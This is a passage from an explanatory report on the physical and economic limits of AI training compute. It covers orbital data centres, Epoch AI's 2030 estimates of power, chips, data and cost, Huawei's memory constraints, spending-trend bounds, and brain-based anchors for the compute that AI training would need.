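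Google's study can't be checked this way because it doesn't give a radiator size and leaves cooling to later work. Its example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometre. If each satellite had 28 kilowatts of power, the study's estimate for one of SpaceX's current Starlink satellites, the cluster would have 2.3 megawatts. A gigawatt would take about 440 such clusters.

### The launch price Google's study requires

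None of these areas rules out a data centre in orbit, but whether one would be profitable depends largely on mass, which the Stefan-Boltzmann law doesn't determine. Forethought estimates that the International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram and that carbon-fibre ones could shed 175. Radiators for a gigawatt would then weigh about 77,000 tonnes at the station's figure, or 5,700 tonnes in carbon fibre. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton for the whole AI1 satellite, or about 14,000 tonnes per gigawatt, so it must be counting on much lighter radiators than the station's, and nobody has yet flown radiators that light at this scale.

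Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turn mass into a yearly cost:

launch cost per kilowatt-year = mass × price per kilogram ÷ (power × lifetime).

The study assumes that a Starlink satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms, lasts five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year. That is within the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centres spend on electricity each year, so the study takes $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch stops being prohibitive. At $3,600 per kilogram, the study's figure for a current Falcon 9 launch, the cost is $14,700 per kilowatt per year. With SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, launching at $200 per kilogram would cost about $570 per kilowatt per year, the bottom of the range for electricity.

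This comparison favours data centres in orbit. The price of electricity on the ground includes the cost of building the power station, but the launch cost excludes the cost of the solar panels and the rest of the satellite. The $200 threshold is therefore at best a necessary condition, and Google's researchers say their work isn't a full economic analysis.

The researchers expect launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if they keep falling by 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubles. Starting from $1,800 per kilogram and a total of 400 tonnes, this would take almost ten doublings, bringing the total to about 370,000 tonnes. SpaceX would have to launch its new rocket, Starship, about 180 times a year for ten years. The required mass depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls with each doubling. The researchers found rates of 18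 to 24 percent, depending on the data they chose. The required mass is about 860,000 tonnes at 18 percent and 100,000 tonnes at 24 percent.

Forethought instead works from the cost of the rocket. It assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly, and carries 150 tonnes. If SpaceX flies each one ten times, a flight costs $14 million, or $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX recovers only the lower stage, the cost is about $228 per kilogram.

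### A sceptical estimate

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, is much less favourable than Forethought's analysis. It uses a cost model by Andrew McCalip that leaves out the chips. The table compares the two for 1 gigawatt over five years, after subtracting the $25.6 billion that Forethought allows for computing hardware:

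| Analysis | Launch price per kg | Cost in orbit | Cost on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $250 | $22.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Forethought | $100 | $9.4 billion | $12.0 billion |
| NSDPI | $1,600 | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion |
| NSDPI | $1 | $58.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| NSDPI, with better satellites | $30 | $15.4 billion | $16.6 billion |

Launch prices explain only part of the gap. In NSDPI's figures, a data centre in orbit costs 3.5 times as much as one on the ground even when launch is almost free. The estimates differ more on the price of the satellites. McCalip's model prices them at $22 per watt, or $22 billion per gigawatt, before any allowance for shade and failures. With launch at $100 per kilogram, Forethought allows less than half as much for everything except the computing hardware, including launch. A commenter on a forum copy of Forethought's analysis,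 *Will we really put data centers in space*, objects that it contains little about how much more complex a satellite is than a modular building.

NSDPI also makes a weak assumption that the satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time, although a dawn-dusk orbit would give them nearly constant sun. Correcting this would cut the $58.9 billion to roughly $36 billion, still twice the cost on the ground. For orbit to cost less than the ground in NSDPI's last case, satellites must cost $10 per watt, produce 100 watts per kilogram and be in sunlight 80 percent of the time, with 1 percent of the chips failing each year. SpaceX's claimed 70 watts per kilogram is about halfway between the 37 in the model's main case and that 100.

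### Failures and radiation

Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year and are not repaired or replaced. After five years, 62 percent (0.91⁵) still work, so the satellites have lost 38 percent of their computing capacity, but their panels and radiators are the same size. To allow for this, Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything but the chips. That may be too much, because the average loss over the five years is about 20 percent.

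The 9 percent annual failure rate comes from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, which had 220 GPU and memory failures among 16,384 chips in 54 days. All of these failures interrupted the run, but some may have needed only a restart, so the rate could be too high. It could also be too low, because conditions in orbit could cause more failures.

Radiation is more likely to make the chips miscalculate than to destroy them. Google's researchers put one of its chips in a proton beam to imitate conditions in orbit. They expect a shielded chip to receive about 750 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and nothing failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rad.

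The same tests produced about one silent error, a wrong result that the chip doesn't report, for every 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, that is about nine per chip per year. A chatbot could tolerate this rate, which would spoil roughly one answer in 3 million. A training run on 100,000 chips would have a silent error every 36 seconds, and the researchers say the effect on training needs further study. They also measured one uncorrectable memory error per 44 rad, or 3.4 per chip per year, far more than the 0.01 to 0.1 that Forethought assumes.

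### Links between satellites

NSDPI considers AI training one of the best early uses for data centres in orbit, because it can tolerate delays in communicating with the ground. Forethought expects orbital data centres to run only finished models at first, because training needs fast connections between satellites. For large models, Forethought's argument is stronger, because at 72 chips per satellite, a training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 satellites to exchange data at every step.

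As with distant sites on the ground, sending enough data is a harder problem than signal delay. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, and Google's researchers think each link needs about 10,000. They plan to reach that rate by flying the satellites 100 to 200 metres apart, because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so the received power falls with the square of the distance. In the laboratory, they have reached 800 gigabits a second in one direction.

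Even a link carrying 10,000 gigabits a second, shared among 72 chips, would give each only 139 gigabits a second, while Google's chips on the ground each exchange data at hundreds of gigabits a second. A satellite could have several such links, but each would need its own laser equipment, aimed at a neighbour whose relative position keeps changing. Google plans to test laser links in orbit with two satellites in 2027.

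## What money, chips and power allow by 2030

A training run needs chips, electricity and money all at once, so whichever is scarcest will limit the size of the largest runs. The usual method is to estimate the largest run that each input would permit and then take the smallest estimate.

In 2024 Epoch AI used this method to ask how large a training run could be by 2030. It examined power, chips, training data and the delays that create the latency wall:

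| Input | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power, linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to run short first and chips second. A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as Epoch estimated for GPT-4. Training compute was then growing fourfold a year, and would reach this level by 2030 if that trend continued.

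Epoch AI deliberately used conservative estimates of supply, so the figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is not an upper bound, and a determined developer might exceed it.

Taking the smallest of several uncertain limits also lowers the estimate. If power and chips each had a 50% chance of allowing a training run of a given size, and the two were independent, the chance that both would allow it would be only 25%. Epoch AI's simulation reduces this effect by correlating the inputs. For example, it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because large investments in one probably come with large investments in the other.

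### Power for one run

Epoch AI first calculated how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other overheads. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to do 4 times as many operations per joule by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold:

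27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts,

or about 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimated that American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024, which would reach 90 by 2030 at 15 percent growth a year. Data centres for other purposes would need about 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could use 80 percent of its share for one training run, or 8 gigawatts.

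The subtraction that gives 30 gigawatts is the weak step in this estimate, because a small change in either of the two larger numbers changes the result a lot. If American data centres grew by 10 percent a year instead of 15, only about 12 gigawatts would be left for AI. If they grew by 20 percent, about 61 gigawatts would be left.

The cost of power stations is a smaller obstacle. A gas plant costs roughly $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt they use. Epoch AI calculated that building and running all the power stations would add only about 20 percent to a developer's spending on H100s. It would add 40 percent to spending on the chips of 2030, which will do more computing per dollar.

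Getting power quickly is harder than paying for it. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new American power plants have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Developers can avoid part of this delay by generating power on site, as SpaceX does with gas turbines at Colossus 2.

### Chips and data

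Most of Nvidia's AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2024 the shortages were in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor, and in advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC's capacity to make the processors was not the bottleneck, since the 2 million H100s expected that year needed only about 5 percent of the relevant production lines. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year and planned to expand it by 60 percent annually through 2026. Epoch AI projected from such plans that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

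To get from world chip production to a single training run, Epoch AI assumed that one developer would hold 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips and could use about 80 percent of its share for training. The central result was a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 100 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, these chips would take about 130 days.

Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips until 2030. This would allow training runs of 1 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This range is closer to a true upper bound because it doesn't depend on what TSMC's other customers are willing to pay.

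The data limit follows from the 6 × N × D rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D ÷ 20, so

training compute = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, which would allow a training run of up to 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could add the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion more tokens. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, a 50-fold uncertainty about the supply produces a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the largest run. Developers can also use models to write new training text. Epoch AI estimated, speculatively, that this would about double the compute needed for a given result, so a shortage of human text would not stop training.

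### How the assumptions look in late 2026

Power capacity at AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. The 99 AI data centres it now tracks have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, two-thirds of what it had expected for all American AI data centres in 2030. Some of the 99 are outside the US, but the list is also far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* says that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the US should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, while the 2024 study estimated 8 gigawatts for the best-supplied company in 2030.

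Chips have also improved faster than the 2024 assumptions, which imply about 4.7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule for a whole site in 2030. NVIDIA's figures for Rubin, which is already on sale, give 7 × 10¹². If OpenAI used 9 gigawatts of Rubin chips for a single 100-day training run at 40 percent utilisation, the run would use 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Individual sites are growing more unevenly. New Carlisle, the largest in Epoch AI's November ranking, has just reached the bottom of the 1-to-5-gigawatt range. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch AI projects that it will rise only from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, a doubling every ten months. Hyperion could then perform 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, so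 a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 would probably need several linked sites.

Chip production is roughly on course to meet the central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for one run. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In a later study of the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia's output grows by the same factor in 2027 and 2028, the world stock will reach about 190 million by the end of 2028. A run of 100 million requires a stock of about 385 million, which the world would reach if Nvidia doubled its output again in 2029.

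Most of that growth comes from faster chips. Nvidia's unit sales are rising by only about 31 percent in 2026, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million, which is near the bottom of the projected range. Memory is still so scarce that Nvidia is considering giving its Rubin Ultra chip as little as 192 gigabytes, when it had reportedly planned about 1,000 gigabytes.

The 2024 study's weakest assumption in hindsight is that one developer could put 26 percent of the world's chips into a run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, only about 9 percent of all those sold. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If one developer held 9 percent and used 80 percent of that for a run, the central estimate would fall from 9 × 10²⁹ to 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still slightly above 2 × 10²⁹.

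### What a trillion dollars buys

Money gives a separate limit. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that price, a trillion dollars buys about 26 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has 1.18 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so 26 gigawatts of similar equipment would hold about 31 million. If they ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, they would do

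31 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

This matches the 2024 result only by coincidence, because that study assumed better chips and a smaller budget. A strict bound would assume full utilisation for a whole year, which raises the figure to 1.9 × 10³⁰.

The cost per gigawatt depends on which power the analyst counts. Epoch AI estimates about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Its 2025 estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT power is 1.14 times server power, so the earlier estimate converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The two estimates are therefore nearly the same, and the lower figure doesn't show that costs have fallen.

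Better chips would raise the limit substantially. According to Epoch AI, the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time, so a chip that does more per watt also does more per dollar. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a trillion dollars would pay for 33 gigawatts of data centers. Filled with Rubin chips, they could do about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same 100 days. If the memory shortage drives up prices, the gain will be smaller.

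The limit is lower if the fleet is split between uses or between companies. Using half of it to serve users, as OpenAI did in 2025, would cut the run on Colossus 2's chips to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the trillion dollars were the whole industry's spending and one company had a fifth of the equipment, that company's largest run would be 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even if it served no users.

Financing matters because a developer can use a trillion dollars' worth of equipment for 100 days without buying it. If the equipment lasts five years, 100 days is 5.5 percent of its life, or about $55 billion of the capital cost. A developer that rents pays only that much, plus electricity and the owner's profit, as long as the owner expects other customers for the remaining time. Owners can also borrow, and may repay the loans years after a site opens. A developer can therefore use equipment worth more than it can spend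 in a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Epoch AI, suggested that a single data centre could cost $200 billion within a few years, as ITPro reported in *$200 billion to build a data center?* (2025). At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 5.3 gigawatts, about the top of the range that Epoch AI considered possible for one campus. The paper also found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, somewhat slower than the recent record for single sites.

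For comparison, Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and that analysts projected $600 to $700 billion for 2026. Not all of this goes to AI. But at the 2026 rate, the four companies would spend a trillion dollars in about a year and a half. The industry could therefore afford that sum, though it is still too much for any one developer to spend on a training run.

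### A limit set by one component

A shortage of a single part can also limit a company's output. American export controls stop Huawei from legally buying foreign HBM, so Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips it could make with Chinese memory:

chips = usable memory produced × Huawei's share ÷ memory per chip.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, devoted about 5,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, along with everything from a smaller producer. In 2026, that would be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips with 96 gigabytes each. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the total is 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output.

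But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. That is seven times what Chinese HBM would permit:

| Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Slower memory of other types | 750,000 | 380,000 |

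Stockpiles weaken a bound on one year's output. Before the controls took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, roughly nine times as much memory as those 240,000 chips need. But a stockpile can only be used once, so the stockpile and new production together still limit total output over several years. Epoch AI expects the Chinese stockpile to run out in 2026.

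Smuggling has no such natural end, and it is hard to measure. Epoch AI inferred the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise from about 1 million to 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Matching Nvidia this way would take about $400 billion worth of smuggled memory a year. The conclusion that Huawei will produce far less than Nvidia is therefore fairly safe, even though the estimate of Huawei's output is uncertain.

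The largest gap in the bound is that chipmakers can substitute other memory for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed one version of its chip, the 950PR, to work with slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. This version specialises in processing a user's input, a stage of running a model that depends less on memory speed. Half of Huawei's chips for 2026 are of this type, and a bound based on HBM would not have counted them.

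The scarcest input can also change. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should widen from 2.7 times to 9 times, because Huawei's manufacturing partner can't buy the most advanced machines for making processors. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking processor layers, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a far more advanced process in 2031.

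In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If one developer got all of that year's output, the developer could perform 0.8 to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a much longer run.

### A training run as expensive as the US economy

Researchers in this field have studied limits on spending for longer. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked how long this growth could last.

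They priced computing at Google's rates for its own AI chips, about $450 for 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the trend, a training run at the end of 2021 would use just over a million times that amount of computing and cost more than $450 million. With the cost doubling every 3.4 months, it would pass the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. It would pass the cost of a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to the same share of today's economy, in October 2024, and US gross domestic product in June 2026.

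Cheaper computing would only slightly delay the point at which the cost passes GDP. That would happen in November 2026 if the computing available per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser also estimated that by December 2025 the trend would require using every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, that would happen only a year later.

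The dates barely move because the trend is so steep. An error in the ceiling shifts the date by

doubling time × log₂(size of the error),

which for a factor of ten is 3.4 × 3.3, or about 11 months. This makes the argument unusually robust. A trend that leads to an impossible result within five years has to break, even if the estimate of what is possible is very rough.

The trend did break. If it had continued, the largest training run would have reached about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by June 2026, about 2,000 times the earlier estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁷ for that date. Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already started, since GPT-3 had fallen below the trend line in 2020. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that training compute appeared to be growing more slowly in the 2020s than in the 2010s.

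Growth slowed, but training compute still rose about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or more than fourfold a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Lohn and Musser had calculated only the latest date by which growth of 11.5-fold a year had to end, which was compatible with fourfold growth, no growth or a decline afterwards. They expected growth to slow gradually, but they also advised policymakers to put more emphasis on training researchers, arguing that progress would depend less on computing power. The bound couldn't support that advice without a forecast of what would follow the old trend.

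Their prediction about the cost of a single training run has held up better. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, which would have cost about $500 million at $2 per hour.

The same argument constrains today's slower growth much less. Epoch AI (2024) estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $500 million in 2025 would cost as much as the current US GDP, about $30 trillion, in 2037. A tenfold error in the ceiling now moves the date by two and a half years instead of 11 months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) concluded that private companies could eventually fund growth to a million times GPT-4's "effective compute" within expected limits on cost and hardware. That measure includes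 gains from better algorithms, so the growth in FLOP would be smaller.

### Will growth slow after 2027?

Growth could slow long before spending reaches such a ceiling. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors don't know what a much larger model would earn, so they will expand in stages and wait for the results of each. Larger projects take longer to finish, which lengthens the wait:

| Investment in computing | Main task | Time needed |
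|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

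Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had access to more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and at the current growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, this would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

A simple calculation gives the same delay. It assumes that the wait grows by a year with each tenfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so each round of expansion takes about four months longer than the one before. Over five rounds, the extra time is 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 months, or five years. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that the wait grows by only four months per tenfold increase, which would reduce the total delay to 20 months.

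Training compute could keep growing for a while after growth in total computing slows, because developers can give training a larger share of the total. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years, so growth in training compute would slow around 2027.

So far, builders have been quicker than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in February 2025 to 946 megawatts of IT power 16 months later. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its later dataset lists 3.7 million H100-equivalents running at the site by January 2028. These records somewhat overstate the speed because Epoch AI measures from the start of construction, after much of the planning and financing. OpenAI's computing power in gigawatts also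 roughly tripled in 2025, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the calculation above.

Finding enough money may be harder than building quickly. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require the world's computing to grow faster than it does now, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the spending of the four largest companies grew by 60 percent a year from $650 billion in 2026, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2030 alone. McKinsey, cited by Quartz, estimates that meeting world demand would take $5.2 trillion of investment in data centres in total through 2030.

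The ceiling rises if AI earns more. Epoch AI points out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so investing trillions would make sense if AI could do even a modest part of their work. If AI companies earned 1 percent of that ($600 billion a year) and spent all of it on equipment that lasted five years, they could maintain a stock worth $3 trillion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that stock would amount to 79 gigawatts.

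This is a good reason not to treat today's budgets as a ceiling, but it doesn't remove the delay. Lenders have to believe the revenue will come before the equipment is built. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. They can be persuaded to pay for each generation of models by revenue from the last, but the argument for a slowdown depends on this gradual expansion.

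Slower growth in computing could greatly delay advances in what AI systems can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Under OpenAI's projection of its own computing, systems would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests. The model assumes that better algorithms also depend on more computing, and that AI systems won't speed up software research enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

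Chip factories set the firmest limit for 2030. A new one takes four to five years, so a factory that a company commits to in 2027 will produce few chips before 2031. Higher revenue could still pay for more packaging lines and power plants by 2030, and for a larger share of the output of advanced factories that already exist or are under construction. The most that money could achieve by then with known chip technology is therefore close to Epoch AI's extreme case, in which AI takes all of TSMC's most advanced output and training runs reach 1 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

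## The brain and evolution as yardsticks for training compute

The limits described so far concern how much computing developers can use. Forecasters also want to know how much an AI system would need for a given ability, such as doing any intellectual task a person can do. Only human brains clearly have that ability, so several forecasters have used them as a yardstick. They estimate how much computing a brain does in a second or a lifetime, or how much all brains have done over evolution, and compare the result with the computing used in training runs.

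### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) considered four methods for answering that question and consulted more than 30 experts.

The mechanistic method counts the signals that neurons send. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating the effect of a signal takes one FLOP, the low end requires 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range extends to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which allows 50 FLOP per signal at the highest count.

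The functional method takes the computing that software needs to do the work of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that a program would need 10⁹ operations a second to do the retina's work and that the whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and fully reproducing its work may take more computing than estimated.

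The communication method infers the brain's computing capacity from how much data its parts can exchange. Carlsmith mentions it mainly to encourage further work and didn't vet its estimates. The fourth, the limit method, uses the brain's energy supply.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10 percent. It is easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary, because a computer may be able to do a task more efficiently than the brain does.

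If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a single H100 almost provides it at 16 bits. Memory is a separate constraint. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

### The limit set by the brain's energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts at a temperature of 310 kelvin (37°C). By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at that temperature releases at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most

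20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Turning this into a bound on FLOP/s takes several assumptions. One is that the brain computes by erasing information, since reversible computing has no such limit. This assumption is fairly safe because neurons signal by letting ions flow through a membrane, then spend energy pumping them back, and biologists know of no mechanism that recovers this energy.

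The limit also depends on how many erasures the analyst assumes per FLOP. It is 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 10 erasures, the figure Forethought used for computer chips, and 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at one.

The weakest assumption is that a computer can imitate the brain with no more FLOP than this exchange rate implies. A pendulum swinging in a vacuum erases almost no information, but a computer that tracks its motion has to keep calculating. Something similar may happen when electric currents add up along the branches of a neuron. If a computer had to simulate such processes in detail, it could need more FLOP than the bound calculated from the brain's 20 watts. The bound holds only if the computer can leave out most of the detail and still perform as well as the brain.

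Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive. He still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because some experts were confident of this and partly because the other methods give lower numbers. His central estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is far below the limit. At 10 erasures per FLOP, a brain running at that rate would use only about one in 670,000 of the erasures its energy supply permits.

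### A lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution

Training a system takes far more computing than running it. Training ResNet-152, an image-recognition model, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, while classifying an image with it takes about 10¹⁰. Cotra therefore used Carlsmith's work to estimate training compute in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" is transformative AI, which she defines as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She calls her reference points anchors.

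The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up and learns. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a low estimate of the compute that training requires. People learn with this little compute, but they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The figure is not a strict lower bound, because a more efficient learning method than the brain's may exist.

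The evolution anchor includes the cost of that design. It counts the computing of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, dominate the total because there are so many of them. With 10²¹ worms alive at any time, each doing about 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined this anchor and put the upper bound at 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

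The evolution anchor is treated as a high estimate because developers who had no idea how to design a mind could, in principle, repeat evolution's search. But that search may have succeeded on Earth by luck. People can only live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer much from Earth about how often it does. If it takes a million planets like Earth on average to produce one intelligent species, repeating the search would take about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Crows and octopuses evolved considerable problem-solving ability separately from apes, which suggests that the early steps toward intelligence weren't rare accidents. The last step to human intelligence happened only once, though, so this evidence doesn't show whether that step was likely.

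Evolution was also inefficient, because it selected animals for reproduction and most of the worms' computation did nothing to improve brains. Developers can select directly for the abilities they want, so they might need far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Another objection is that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Cotra expects this amount to be modest because, as she understands it, running a video game takes about as much computation as running the AI that plays it. If the same were true of an evolutionary simulation, including the environment would only double the total.

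### Scaling up neural networks

Cotra put 65 percent of her weight on three anchors between these extremes. They assume that a transformative model would be a larger version of the neural networks of 2020 and would do about as much computing per second as a brain. Training compute is then

F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the model needs per second of experience. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain's.

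P is the number of parameters. Networks typically do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. Cotra estimates that the model has to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to match human speech, reading and reactions. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She uses about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain.

The term K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. Cotra estimated K and α from machine-learning theory and experiments.

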